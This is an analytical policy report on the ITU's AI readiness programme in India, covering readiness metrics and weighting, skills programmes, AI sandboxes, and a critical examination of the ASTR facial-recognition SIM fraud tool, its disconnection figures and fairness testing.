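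The opposing view is that electricity, connectivity, data and skills come first. GPUs are of little use without reliable power, and a thousand high-end ones, with their servers and cooling, draw more than a megawatt around the clock. The ITU reports that developed economies have more than twice as much electricity supply per head as developing ones. This average probably understates the gap for the poorest countries, because the developing group includes much richer ones.

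The evidence on connectivity is stronger, and it complicates the argument for building more networks. *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026* (Baburajan, 2026), citing figures from the mobile operators' association GSMA, reports that 4G coverage in Africa reached 83 per cent in 2025 while 64 per cent of people remained offline. At most 17 per cent of people lived outside 4G coverage, so at least 47 per cent were offline despite having it. Price is one likely reason. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1 per cent of average income, about three times the international target of 2 per cent. A lack of devices also matters, but it does not explain the whole gap, since 66 per cent of Africans owned a mobile phone in 2025 and only 36 per cent were online.

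The ITU's trial projects also revealed obstacles that more GPUs would not have removed. In some countries, the AI systems worked efficiently but local services lacked the infrastructure to act on their predictions. Other countries had rich local knowledge that nobody had digitised.

The second view seems right about everyday use in low-income countries. A team can rent compute from another continent within minutes, but power grids, affordable phone plans and trained teachers have to be in place locally. The compute argument is stronger for countries such as India, which already have many engineers and a large domestic market and want to train their own models.

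Waiting for everyone to get online would still be a mistake, because one clinic with a working connection can use AI on behalf of hundreds of patients who have none. The World Bank sees promise in "small AI", its term for modest systems for local problems, which poorer countries are already adopting. These systems need far less compute than the largest models, but they need local data and someone who can maintain them.

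Few countries measure digital skills, so the skills shortage is harder to compare with the others. By 2025 only eight countries had given the ITU data on overall digital skills, and in those eight the share of internet users with at least basic skills ranged from 16 to 74 per cent.

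## Assessing a country's readiness and training its people

The Lab's first pillar, assessing a country's AI readiness, should come before the second, training its people, but the timetable in the ITU's concept note does not quite follow this order. It has no separate step for assessing the country, only a 12-hour course in months 3 and 4 based on the ITU's readiness report, and the ITU already allocates compute in month 3. A government could assess itself before it asks for a Lab, or during the early talks about components. Otherwise it would choose its training before learning how to look for gaps.

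### Six factors and thirteen dimensions

The ITU built its method from examples of AI in use, including fire monitoring in Brazil and software that screens patients for diabetic eye disease. In 2024 it identified six factors that help AI projects succeed: open data, research, deployment (networks, compute and other infrastructure), standards, open source, and sandboxes for experiments. It then collected regional projects through the trial event in Riyadh, which it calls a Plugfest.

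The ITU derived thirteen *dimensions* from the project reports and published them in January 2026 in version 2.0 of *AI Ready*. A dimension is an aspect of AI use in which a country, company or other organisation can be more or less advanced. The ITU consulted 88 experts from 38 countries, including 55 from developing countries.

| Dimension | What it covers | Related factors |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model marketplace | Exchange of existing datasets and models | Open data, open source |
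| Generated content marketplace | New datasets, models and services made with AI | Open data, open source |
| Cross-domain correlation | Similar tasks in different fields where the same AI methods might work | Open data, standards |
| Contextualization and regional impact | Adapting AI to local conditions; spreading local solutions abroad | Open data, research, deployment |
| Integration of AI in workflows | Time, money and effort saved in existing work | Standards |
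| Human interface | Ease of use, local languages, special needs | Standards, deployment |
| Strategy alignment | Coordination between ministries, companies and universities | Standards |
| Collaboration with AI | Joint work by people and AI, compared with either alone | Open source, standards |
| Impact of humans | Skills of AI specialists, experts in other fields and ordinary users | Sandbox |
| AI and policy | Rules for AI; simulations of a policy's effects | Sandbox, deployment |
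| AI for inclusion | Access for disabled people, women and speakers of regional languages | Sandbox |
| Granular priorities | Fit with local needs, such as a particular crop or disease | Deployment |
| Digital infrastructure | Devices, compute, connectivity and energy | Deployment |

Eight of the thirteen dimensions relate to standards or sandboxes, both of which the ITU supplies, while only one relates to research. This imbalance could tilt the recommendations towards the ITU's own services, though it does not necessarily distort a country's scores, because the ITU plans to calculate those within each dimension. Oddly, the ITU also has no factor for a trained workforce, which most people would count among the main conditions for using AI. It links the dimension on human skills only to sandboxes, where people could use the training materials.

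Each dimension has a list of metrics. Some are simple counts, such as the number of data centres or the number of sign languages a service supports. Others come from a single project, such as the average number of days crews spend fighting a fire, which was 31 in Brazil's Pantanal wetlands in 2024. A few would be very hard to measure, including whether an AI interface can recognise an appropriate joke in the local language.

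A fire brigade would learn more from metrics like the first of these than from a national average of broadband speeds. But nobody can compare the brigade's result with a school's, or easily combine the two into a national score. The ITU leaves the method of measurement to experts in each field and gives no target value or data source for most of the metrics.

*AI Ready* also contains a simpler version for policymakers, with five broad dimensions: data, digital infrastructure, digital skills, innovation ecosystem and AI policy. ITU's slide briefing for governments, *AI for Good* (2026), refers to these five rather than the thirteen. In the simpler version, "indices" are subheadings such as "connectivity" and "digital literacy", whereas in the full method they are settings through which users express their own priorities.

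### How weights change a score

In the full method, an index is either a filter or a weight. A *filter* excludes (0) or includes (1) a metric. A *weight*, from 0 to 1, sets how much the metric counts. Users can also apply both to whole dimensions.

Suppose a country scores 0.9 for network coverage and 0.3 for compute per head, on scales from 0 to 1. These illustrative numbers do not describe India. The ITU requires a composite score from weighted metrics but gives no formula, so the table uses a weighted average, which multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the weights.

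| Weight on coverage | Weight on compute | Calculation | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | (0.9 + 0.06) ÷ 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 1 | (0.18 + 0.3) ÷ 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 ÷ 1 | 0.9 |

The country is the same in all four rows. A government that mainly wants to give farmers advice by phone might have a good reason to choose the second row's weights, because coverage matters more for that purpose than a large stock of processors in the country. But a government that only wanted a better score would choose the same weights, or filter out compute.

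The ITU addresses this objection by asking countries, for a fair comparison, to publish their weights in a policy paper and show the result from a baseline model, which uses the same metrics for everyone. A reader who sees 0.8 next to 0.6 can then ask why compute counted for so little. These conditions help, but the ITU attaches them only to rankings of self-assessments. Countries may keep their assessments private, and the ITU describes no penalty for a minister who quotes only the 0.8.

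Publishing the weights also doesn't show how a raw number is converted into a score. India's national pool has about 26 GPUs per million people. India would score 0.26 if full marks required 100 GPUs per million people, and 0.026 if they required 1,000. The ITU has not published a scale for compute, although the choice of scale could matter more than any of the weights.

### The self-assessment toolkit

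The ITU plans to build the method into software called the AI Readiness Enablement Toolkit. A user uploads documents, such as reports on farming or health projects, and the toolkit converts them into records in a standard format and stores them in a shared knowledge base, which the ITU hosts in the AI for Good Sandbox. A large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) looks up relevant records and uses them to assess the user's position, identify gaps and recommend next steps. The results appear on a dashboard.

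In the ITU's example, a country new to AI wants to concentrate on agriculture and education. Its officials upload material on those fields and receive two assessments, one from the baseline model and one from a version adjusted to the country's priorities. They can start with the baseline alone if they lack the staff or money to adjust the model.

A government can also inflate its result through its choice of documents, and publishing the weights would not reveal this. Ministries write up their successes more often than their failures, and the ITU suggests "deployment stories" and "best practices" as material. If officials upload ten reports on successful clinics and none on clinics without electricity, even the baseline result could be too high. Publishing a list of the documents would help, as would including some material from outside the government.

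Language models also make mistakes, and may score the same evidence differently on different days. The ITU requires expert-written descriptions of each field for checking the data, but it does not specify a test of the scores. It could have human assessors score the same documents and compare their scores with the model's.

To protect private data, the ITU requires that users run the toolkit locally, that their data stay in the country and that the toolkit delete uploaded documents after training. Only the processed records would pass to the shared knowledge base. The design is sensible, but these records can still contain sensitive information from the original documents, so a health ministry would want to check them before they leave the country.

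The ITU planned to launch a demonstration pilot of the toolkit in July 2026, but no public source shows that the pilot began. AI for Good's *AI Readiness hackathon* (2026), a web page for a contest that ended in Riyadh on 14 September, says the ITU "is also designing" the toolkit. That wording may predate July, since registration opened on 1 May. The page also says participants will work closely with the toolkit, so some version probably existed by the summer. No public source reports a completed self-assessment by India or any of the other nine pilot countries.

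The contest helped supply material for the toolkit. Teams of up to four competed for US$3,000 in prizes by describing uses of AI in education, agriculture, health or finance and collecting national policy papers for the knowledge base. ITU experts were to review the submissions. If the ITU relies heavily on such events, the knowledge base will cover host countries better than others.

### Published country rankings

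A published ranking applies one set of indicators to every country, usually from existing international statistics. Governments do not choose the weights or supply the evidence, so they are less able to overstate their readiness. However, the indicators may have little to do with what a given country wants from AI. CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework* notes that the ITU presents its method as a contribution to training and cooperation, not as a ranking.

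India's position varies widely from one ranking to another. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI placed India third in its 2025 Global AI Vibrancy Tool, behind the United States and China. The tool covers areas including research, talent, investment, policy and infrastructure, and gives heavy weight to national totals. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, ranked India 36th of 170 countries in its 2025 index of readiness for "frontier technologies", a group that includes AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index ranked India 72nd of 174, using data up to 2023 on digital infrastructure, education and labour policy, innovation, and regulation.

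Here too, India looks strong on totals and weak on per-person figures, which explains much of the spread. In UNCTAD's index, India came third for research, measured by the number of publications and patents. It came 99th for internet use and speed, and 113th for skills, measured by years of schooling and the share of workers in highly skilled jobs.

Other UN bodies also assess countries' AI readiness. The UN Development Programme (UNDP)'s *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national assessments that the agency completed between 2024 and 2026 in response to government demand. Ten more are under way. The ITU plans to match its method to other frameworks only after the first round of self-assessments. Until then, a ministry that already has a UNDP assessment would have to work out for itself how it relates to the ITU's.

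### The skills programmes

The second pillar is further along because most of its programmes existed before the Lab. The participation figures in the table come from the ITU's briefing for governments.

| Programme | Participants | Activity | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Skills Coalition | Beginners to advanced learners | Online courses | No figure in the briefing |
| Innovation Factory | Start-ups | Year-long pitching competition and business support | More than 60 competitions in over 80 countries |
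| Robotics for Good Youth Challenge | Young people aged about 10 to 18 | Team robotics competition | More than 7,500 participants in over 25 countries, 40% of them girls |
| Machine learning challenges | Students and developers | Contests to solve a set technical problem | 15,000 participants in more than 100 competitions |

The AI Skills Coalition requires the least from a country. A ministry can join as a partner and offer its staff or citizens online courses at beginner, intermediate and advanced levels. The robotics contest needs teachers, equipment and a venue. It already runs in countries outside the ten pilots. FAO's *Join the Robotics for Good Youth Challenge Across Africa* (2026) lists events in Abidjan, Abuja and Nairobi within eight days of each other in May 2026.

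A *hackathon* is a short contest in which teams build or design something for a set task. A country in the Lab programme would hold its own hackathon on problems it chooses with the ITU. It can also set up a local chapter of the Innovation Factory and one for youth robotics. Both chapters could keep running after the Lab's first ten months.

In *training of trainers*, the ITU teaches a small group who then teach others. If 20 officials each train 50 colleagues, one course reaches 1,000 more people. But the trainers need time to teach alongside their normal jobs, and they can pass their own mistakes on to the people they train. The ITU offers training at different levels for generalists, specialists and AI professionals, and the country's focal point decides who attends. The ITU also teaches people to use the sandbox, with datasets and examples from their own region.

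The 12-hour readiness course mixes online and in-person teaching. It would allow about 55 minutes for each of the thirteen dimensions if the time were divided evenly. That is enough for officials to learn the vocabulary and perhaps how to organise a self-assessment, but not how to judge whether a hospital's diagnostic software is safe.

### The two start-up figures

In the main text of its July press release on the Lab, AI for Good (2026) says the Innovation Factory engaged "over 200 startups from 88 countries", but a photo caption gives the number engaged as "more than 1,000 AI startups from over 80 countries". The figures differ because, according to the ITU's briefing, the programme received more than 1,000 applications and selected more than 200 start-ups to pitch, or roughly one in five.

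The smaller figure is the better measure of the programme's reach, because an unsuccessful applicant may have done no more than fill in a form, and some start-ups may have applied more than once. Even the 200 only had a chance to present their business. A government cannot tell from either figure how many start-ups received investment, found customers or survived.

### India's rank in AI skills

At the October workshop, Scindia said India ranks first in the world in "relative AI skill penetration", IANS reported. The claim matches Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics on AI. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) gives India's score as 3.0.

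The figure comes from LinkedIn profiles. For each occupation, LinkedIn works out which skills are most characteristic of its members' profiles and what share of those are AI skills. It then compares a country's share with the global average for the same occupations. If 6 of the 50 most characteristic skills of software engineers in one country are AI skills, against 4 of 50 worldwide, the country scores 1.5 for that occupation. India's score of 3.0 means that AI skills are about three times as common on Indian profiles as on those of people in similar jobs worldwide.

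The measure adjusts for occupation, so a country could score well with a small number of engineers if AI skills were common among them. India's score therefore does not show that it has the most people with AI skills, although ThePrint describes it as having more workers who list them than any other country. The skills are also self-reported and untested. Someone who has taken a weekend course can list "machine learning", as can someone who has worked in the field for ten years, and the way people describe their own skills may differ between countries.

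Earlier editions of the AI Index warned of a larger problem: LinkedIn covers less than 40 per cent of India's workforce, so its results for the country may be incomplete. Most Indian farmers, builders and shopkeepers have no profile. India can be first on this measure and 113th for skills in UNCTAD's index because LinkedIn compares people in similar jobs, while UNCTAD looks at the whole population.

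There is also a gap between men and women. Indian women score 1.9, up from 1.61 a year earlier and higher than American women at 1.71, according to DT Next's *Women in India top AI-related skills globally, higher than US*. If the 1.9 and the 3.0 use the same global average, Indian men must score well above 3.0. ThePrint reports that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country, so some of the people India trains work elsewhere.

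The ranking is still useful evidence that Indian professionals have taken up AI skills quickly, or at least believe that employers want them. It is weak evidence about the farmer, doctor and teacher in Scindia's test of AI.

### India's share of GitHub projects

The minister's other figure, India's 5.2 per cent share of open-source AI projects with at least ten stars on GitHub, also comes from the 2026 AI Index. DT Next reports that the figure is for 2025, when the United States had 31.7 per cent. The American share was nearly 80 per cent in 2011. The ten-star threshold excludes most private experiments and student exercises. Stanford HAI counts 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub in total.

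The ten-star threshold greatly reduces India's share. *India's AI profile rises, but gaps remain, finds Stanford study* (D'Monte, 2025) reported India's share of AI-related projects in 2024 as 19.9 per cent, close behind the United States at 23.4 per cent. The 19.9 per cent comes from the previous edition of the index. Among projects with at least ten stars, India's share is about three quarters lower and the American share about a third higher. This suggests that an American project is around five times as likely as an Indian one to reach ten stars, but the estimate is rough because the figures cover different years and Stanford HAI may have changed its method.

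OpenUK, a British organisation for open technology, found a similar pattern. India ranked second in the world for contributors to generative AI projects, with 695,000 in 2025, but sixth for widely followed AI projects, with 60 that had at least 1,000 stars. That number had grown by 50 per cent in a year, the fastest rise of any country.

Scindia chose the stricter of the two Stanford figures, although the other would have sounded far more impressive. His figure still counts a small tool with ten stars the same as a library that thousands of companies use. In *AI Ready*, the ITU recommends an even stricter measure, contributions to the leading open-source language models. Neither measure includes companies' private software, so both miss much of the work of India's large IT firms.

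### Whether courses and contests change practice

The ITU's published figures for its skills programmes are counts of applications, participants, competitions and solutions. None of its documents on the Lab cites a study of whether participants later worked differently, and no independent evaluation of these programmes is publicly known.

Sign-up figures can also overstate participation. According to Zindi's *The AI Telco Troubleshooting Challenge by ITU* (2025), 1,300 people joined a contest with €35,000 in prizes, but only 251 were active. Zindi's *AIntuition* (2024) lists 211 people who joined a two-day contest on AI for public services and 21 who were active. Such drop-out is normal for free online events, and the active participants may have learned a lot. But the ITU's total of 15,000 participants in machine learning challenges could include many who only signed up. The same briefing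 reports more than 200 open-source solutions from these challenges, about one for every 75 participants.

Research on other contests gives some reason for optimism, at least when the prizes are large. In *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017), David McKenzie studied a business-plan competition in Nigeria. Winners received about US$50,000 each, and the organisers chose many of them by lottery from the semi-finalists. Three years later, the winners were more likely than the losers to run a business and to employ at least ten people. McKenzie attributed this mainly to the money, which let the winners buy equipment and hire staff. A hackathon that divides US$3,000 among several teams is unlikely to have the same effect.

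The ITU could find out fairly cheaply whether its programmes work. The Innovation Factory turns away about four in five applications, so the ITU could compare start-ups that were narrowly accepted with those that were narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar at first, and a survey two years later could show whether those that pitched had more customers or employees. For the readiness course, the ITU could offer places to some ministries a few months before others and see whether the first ministries changed how they buy or test AI systems. India would be a good place to try this because it has 28 states and many more officials to train than one course can take.

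## The AI sandbox and the tests run in it

Officials who learn to judge AI systems also need somewhere to test them, which the Lab's third pillar provides through the AI for Good Sandbox. People in AI policy use the word "sandbox" for three quite different things.

### Three meanings of "sandbox"

A *technical sandbox* is a set of computers, data and software where developers can test a system without affecting live services or their users. A *regulatory sandbox* is a legal arrangement in which a regulator lets a company try a new product on real customers for a limited time under relaxed or adapted rules. India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 allows the government to create them for telecoms. A *policy simulator* is a model of an economy or a public service that officials use to estimate the effects of a policy, such as how many more patients would see a doctor if every district hospital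 had diagnostic software.

The ITU offers a technical sandbox for "experimentation and validation", according to its concept note. The toolkits in the Lab's first pillar are meant for "what if" questions, though the two purposes overlap a little because the ITU suggests that officials can also use the sandbox to choose between strategies.

The ITU offers a technical sandbox, not a regulatory one. Only national authorities can relax national rules, so the ITU could not create a regulatory sandbox alone. A hospital that tests software on its patients' records in the ITU's sandbox must still follow Indian data protection law. The ITU also promises tests "under real local conditions before deployment". Developers can simulate those conditions in a technical sandbox with local data, but a trial on actual patients is a field trial and may need a regulator's permission.

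### The pipeline in ITU-T Y.3172

The ITU bases its sandbox training on Y.3172, a standard it published in 2019 for machine learning in telecom networks. The standard divides a machine-learning system into a *pipeline* of seven parts, called nodes, each with one job. Engineers can then replace one node without rebuilding the others, or combine nodes from different suppliers.

One example is ASTR (Artificial Intelligence and Facial Recognition powered Solution for Telecom SIM Subscriber Verification), the DoT's tool for finding people who obtain SIM cards under false identities. The Centre for Development of Telematics (C-DOT), a government research centre under the DoT, built it. ASTR mainly searches subscriber records for the same face under several names. C-DOT does not describe ASTR in the terms of Y.3172, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

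| Node | Job | In ASTR |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Produces the data | Phone companies' subscriber records, with photographs |
| Collector | Gathers data from the sources | Software that brings together the companies' records |
| Preprocessor | Cleans the data and puts them in a common format | Cropping and straightening of faces |
| Model | Turns the data into an output | Comparison of faces, to group those that look alike |
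| Policy | Applies rules to the output | A rule on which groups count as suspicious |
| Distributor | Sends the result to the right place | Delivery of each company's list of suspect numbers |
| Sink | Acts on the result | The phone company, which checks the user again and may cut off the number |

Suppose a man buys four SIM cards with four forged identity cards, all bearing his photograph. The model converts each photograph into a list of numbers, with similar faces getting similar lists, and the four lists nearly match. In 2023 the DoT gave the threshold as a match of 97.5 per cent. This figure measures similarity, not the probability that two photographs show the same person. The policy node then applies its rule about one face with several names, and the distributor sends the phone numbers to the companies that issued them.

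In Y.3172, the sandbox is an area isolated from the live pipeline, where engineers train and test a model by running copies of the pipeline on simulated data or data from the live network. Management software called an orchestrator can then move the approved model into the live pipeline. If C-DOT tested a new version of ASTR this way, the output would not reach the phone companies, so nobody would lose a phone number because of the test.

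Testing the whole pipeline makes sense because a good model can produce bad results if another node is faulty. For example, the preprocessor might distort photographs from one company's older files, or the policy node's rule might treat a woman who took her husband's surname between two purchases as one face with two identities.

### Fairness, robustness and safety as test results

According to IANS, the workshop's participants wanted a sandbox that checks systems for fairness, robustness and safety. Each of these can mean almost anything in a speech, but a tester can turn them into measurements:

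- *Fairness*: the system's results or errors do not differ between groups, such as men and women, by more than a set amount.
- *Robustness*: the system's performance does not fall by more than a set amount when the input is poor or someone tampers with it.
- *Safety*: the system's failures do not cause more than a set level of harm, counting what happens to people after a mistake.

The tester has to set the limits for an acceptable result before the test, because otherwise a ministry that has already paid for a system can call any result good enough. The ITU lists "validation mechanisms" among its sandbox training topics, but its concept note includes no limits of its own.

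A robustness test of ASTR could use photographs of the same person taken ten years apart, in bad light or on a cheap scanner, along with photographs of siblings. It should also include deliberate attempts to evade detection. In IANS's *Misuse of SIMs may attract up to 3 years' imprisonment* (2026), the DoT describes a SIM seller in Chhattisgarh who activated 25 connections using citizens' documents without their knowledge. ASTR would have no repeated face to detect if such a seller submitted each victim's own photograph.

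The main safety concern is what else an honest person loses when their phone number is wrongly disconnected. Many Indian banks send login codes by text message. The DoT also shares a list of disconnected numbers, with reasons, on its Digital Intelligence Platform, which had more than 1,200 member organisations, including banks and police forces, according to the Ministry of Communications' *Union Minister Shri Jyotiraditya Scindia highlights measures* (2026). A mistake can therefore spread quickly from a phone company to a bank. A good safety test would measure how long a wrongly disconnected person needs to recover everything they lost.

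### India's testing standards

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the DoT's technical body, published its fairness standard, TEC 57050:2023, three years before the workshop. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe its procedure. Two of the three work at TEC, so this is an insiders' account. The assessment has three steps:

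1. The assessor fills in a questionnaire on the data, the model and the conditions of use, and rates the risk of bias as high, medium or low.
2. The assessor picks fairness metrics that suit the system, and sets a threshold for each.
3. The assessor tests the system in various scenarios and compares the results across groups, for example by gender or age.

Two of the possible metrics are common in fairness research. *Statistical parity difference* is the gap between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable outcome. *Equal opportunity difference* is the same gap, measured only among people who deserve that outcome. The standard then combines several metrics into a *Bias Index* for each attribute, such as gender, and combines these indices into one *Fairness Score* for the whole system. A score near 1 means little bias. Good results on age and region could hide a bad one on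 gender, so a buyer should also ask for the separate indices.

The standard only partly fits ASTR, because it focuses on data in tables and on models that learn from labelled examples, whereas ASTR works with photographs. An assessor could still apply the metrics to ASTR's table of flagged numbers, but would get little help finding out why the model confuses some faces. Agarwal and colleagues propose extending the standard to images, text and large language models. For images, they suggest checking that the training photographs represent each group properly and testing a model on photographs from a different collection. They warn that facial recognition can make more errors for groups underrepresented in the training photographs.

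The robustness standard is newer. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, described it as still in development, but by October 2026 Scindia counted it among TEC's finished standards. Testers can also draw on international standards. IEEE 3129-2023, for example, sets out tests for the robustness of image recognition services, which is close to what ASTR does.

Incident-reporting standards cover failures after a system is in use. TEC's work on them resembles the proposal in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), which lists the fields every incident record should contain. These include the date, place and name of the system, which existing databases already record, plus the cause, the severity and the type of harm. With common fields, an analyst could count how often, say, poor photographs led to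 wrongful disconnections at different companies. The count would depend on companies reporting their own mistakes, which they have little reason to do.

Developers can use the TEC standards on their own systems, and auditors can use them to certify someone else's. Use is voluntary. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) says that India has no general AI law that could require it and no clear plan for one, and recommends adding AI incidents to existing telecom rules. Barton reports in *TRAI lays out guidelines for responsible AI adoption in telecoms* that the telecom regulator, TRAI, has since published draft guidelines on AI in networks and services, with comments due by 27 November 2026. A ministry could already make the fairness standard binding on its own suppliers by asking for a Fairness Score in its tenders.

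Scindia also mentioned a National Working Group on AI Standardisation, which TEC set up to align Indian work with that of ITU-T, the ITU's standards arm. IANS does not give the group's members, starting date or programme. Such national groups usually prepare their country's proposals for international standards and advise on which foreign standards to adopt. If India's group persuaded the ITU to adopt the TEC fairness procedure, developers in the other nine pilot countries might use it too, since the Lab promotes ITU standards.

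### What ASTR's figures show

ASTR won a 2025 WSIS Prize, an award the ITU helps to run for digital projects. In the entry, which the ITU published as *AI & Facial Recognition Powered Solution for Telecom SIM Subscriber Verification*, C-DOT reports that ASTR had analysed over 1.34 billion mobile connections and detected more than 8.1 million fraudulent ones (about 6 in every 1,000), of which phone companies cut off 7.7 million (95 per cent).

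The 95 per cent does not measure ASTR's accuracy, because a company cuts off a flagged connection when the user fails *re-verification*, a second identity check. Fraudsters with forged papers usually fail it, but so does an honest customer who misses the message, is working in another state or cannot get to a shop in time. C-DOT names older people, the poor and migrants among those who should benefit from ASTR, and they may well be the most likely to miss a deadline. Users are also not guaranteed a chance to re-verify. In *Effectiveness of Sanchar Saathi Portal* (2025), the Department of Telecommunications told parliament that it "generally" offers one before acting.

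Earlier counts help a little. The first row below comes from Entrackr, and the second from Rediff's *Telcos Disconnect 73 Lakh Mobile Connections*.

| Time of count | Flagged | Cut off | Share cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 40.87 lakh (4.1 million) | 36.61 lakh | 90% |
| August 2024 | about 81 lakh (8.1 million) | about 73 lakh | 90% |
| 2025 prize entry | more than 81 lakh | 77 lakh | 95% |

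The number of flagged connections hardly changed between the last two rows, while the number cut off rose by about 4 lakh, probably because the companies were working through a backlog. By the time of the prize entry, only about 4 lakh flagged connections were still in service, and some may have been waiting for a check. Very few customers flagged by ASTR keep their numbers. This could mean that ASTR rarely flags honest customers or that honest customers find re-verification hard to pass, and the published figures are consistent with both explanations.

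The second explanation is worth taking seriously because fraud is rare. In an invented example, 5,000 of 1 million connections are fraudulent. This share, 0.5 per cent, is the *base rate*. A tool that catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent connections and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the honest ones would flag 4,500 fraudulent connections and 4,975 honest ones. It would be right about more than 99 per cent of all connections, but more than half of those it flagged would be honest.

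C-DOT reports no error rate for ASTR in the prize entry, and no fairness or robustness test. Even if only 2 per cent of the 7.7 million disconnections were mistakes, 154,000 legitimate connections would have been cut off. The DoT could estimate the error rate by tracing the users of a random sample of disconnected numbers, although fraudsters would be hard to find. With 2,000 cases, it could measure a rate of around 5 per cent to within about one percentage point. A simpler first step would be to publish how many connections the companies later restored.

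### A worked fairness test

A fairness test compares these errors between groups. The numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that a tool like ASTR often mistakes a change of surname for a second identity and so flags more honest women than men.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent connections | 100 | 100 |
| Fraudulent connections flagged | 90 | 90 |
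| Honest connections flagged | 50 | 200 |
| All connections flagged | 140 (1.4%) | 290 (2.9%) |
| Honest connections left alone | 9,850 of 9,900 (99.5%) | 9,700 of 9,900 (98.0%) |

The favourable outcome here is keeping one's connection without trouble. The tool leaves 98.6 per cent of men's connections and 97.1 per cent of women's alone, a statistical parity difference of 0.015. Among honest users, who deserve the favourable outcome, the equal opportunity difference is also about 0.015.

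An honest woman is four times as likely as an honest man to get a flag (200 against 50). Yet the tool would easily pass on both results under a rule often used in fairness software, which accepts any difference below 0.1. Differences between percentages are always small when the outcome is rare, so for a tool like ASTR the assessor should also compare ratios.

The result also depends on which outcome the assessor defines as favourable. If that outcome were the detection of fraud, the equal opportunity difference would be zero, because the tool catches 90 of 100 fraudulent connections in each group. The choice of metrics in the second step of the TEC procedure can therefore determine the test result.

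The four-to-one gap could also widen at re-verification. Suppose 10 per cent of the flagged honest men fail it and 20 per cent of the flagged honest women do, perhaps because fewer of the women keep their own identity papers. Then 5 honest men and 40 honest women lose their numbers, a ratio of eight to one. An assessor who tested only the software would miss this doubling of the gap.

### The 7.14 crore disconnections

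At the workshop, Scindia credited Sanchar Saathi with more than 7.14 crore (71.4 million) disconnections. ASTR accounts for a small part of them. Sanchar Saathi is a website and app where people can report suspected fraud, see which mobile connections are registered in their name and block a lost phone. The DoT also uses the name for its wider campaign against phone fraud, which includes ASTR. In March 2025, when the total stood at 3.40 crore, the Department of Telecommunications divided it up for parliament:

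| Reason for disconnection | Crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ASTR analysis | 0.78 | 23% |
| Information from other organisations | 0.53 | 16% |
| More connections than one person may hold | 1.19 | 35% |
| Users' own requests on Sanchar Saathi | 0.90 | 26% |

More than three quarters of the disconnections did not come from ASTR, and many did not involve fraud. Users can request a disconnection with either of two buttons, "Not My Number" and "Not Required", and the second is for connections they no longer need. People can also exceed the usual limit of nine connections by buying SIM cards for their family. Open Magazine's wording, "fraudulent or irregular", is therefore more accurate than "fraudulent" alone, though even "irregular" is harsh for a SIM card that its owner has stopped using.

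ASTR's share has since shrunk. By July 2026, it accounted for 88 lakh (0.88 crore) disconnections, according to IANS's *Govt disconnects over 88 lakh suspicious mobile connections to tackle cyber frauds* (2026). That is about 12 per cent of Scindia's total. If the two totals cover the same things, Sanchar Saathi's disconnections grew by 3.74 crore after March 2025, of which ASTR contributed only about 0.10 crore.

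On the day of the workshop, a junior minister told another ITU event that the government had disconnected over 82 lakh fraudulent mobile connections using ASTR, according to IANS's *Govt disconnects over 82 lakh fraudulent mobile connections via ASTR* (2026). In February, the government had given parliament a figure of 88 lakh. The lower figure was probably out of date, because it also appears in Storyboard18's *13.6 mn mobile nos disconnected based on citizens feedback*, which dates from when the Sanchar Saathi app had 44 lakh downloads. By October 2026, the app had around 250 lakh (25 million).

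By October 2026 the public had filed 12.80 lakh reports of suspected fraud, which led to more than 50 lakh disconnections, according to IANS's *Sanchar Saathi crosses 30 crore visits* (2026). That is about four disconnections per report. The DoT analyses the reports together instead of acting on each one, so a few complaints can expose a whole network of fraudsters, but they can also lead to the disconnection of a number that nobody complained about.

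The 7.14 crore figure is a poor measure of what AI contributed, but the campaign still had a purpose. The junior minister put Indians' 2024 losses to this kind of fraud at more than Rs 22,800 crore (228 billion rupees), and ASTR may well have prevented a good deal more.

### The privacy dispute over Sanchar Saathi

On 28 November 2025 the DoT ordered phone makers to install the Sanchar Saathi app on all new handsets for the Indian market within 90 days and to ensure that nobody disabled or restricted its functions. Opposition politicians called it a snooping app. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected to a compulsory government app on every phone, particularly one that asks for access to call records and text messages on some devices. The critics worried most that a later update could give the app functions its users had never agreed to.

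The government replied that the app protects people from fraud and theft and does not spy on them. Scindia said that the app could not be used for snooping and that users were free to delete it, which seemed to conflict with the text of the order. On 3 December the government withdrew the requirement, saying that enough people were installing the app by choice.

The withdrawal settled the question of the app but did not affect ASTR. ASTR uses the photographs that customers gave their phone companies when they bought a SIM card, so people who delete the app or never install it remain in ASTR's data. In the prize entry, C-DOT writes only that the system "can be designed" to process biometric data in line with data protection law, and does not say what ASTR does with the photographs, how long it keeps them or who may search them.

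In August 2026, the DoT planned to use subscribers' photographs to enforce the limit on SIM cards, according to Hindustan Times' *DoT to use subscriber photos to enforce nine-SIM limit* (2026). This would give face matching a larger role. But three days later, Hindustan Times' *Government scraps plan for shared biometric database of telecom users* (2026) reported that the final rules on identifying phone users no longer included the common biometric database that the DoT had proposed in a draft the year before.

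### India's earlier sandbox work with the ITU

ASTR, an Indian government system, won an ITU prize, but no public source connects it with the AI for Good Sandbox. The best-documented sandbox work by the two organisations is a hackathon they held in 2024 under the "AI Bharat 5G/6G Sandbox" initiative (Bharat is another name for India). Neeraj Mittal, then the telecom secretary, launched the initiative. *Shaping the Future of Telecommunications* (Bustos Iliescu) gives the details.

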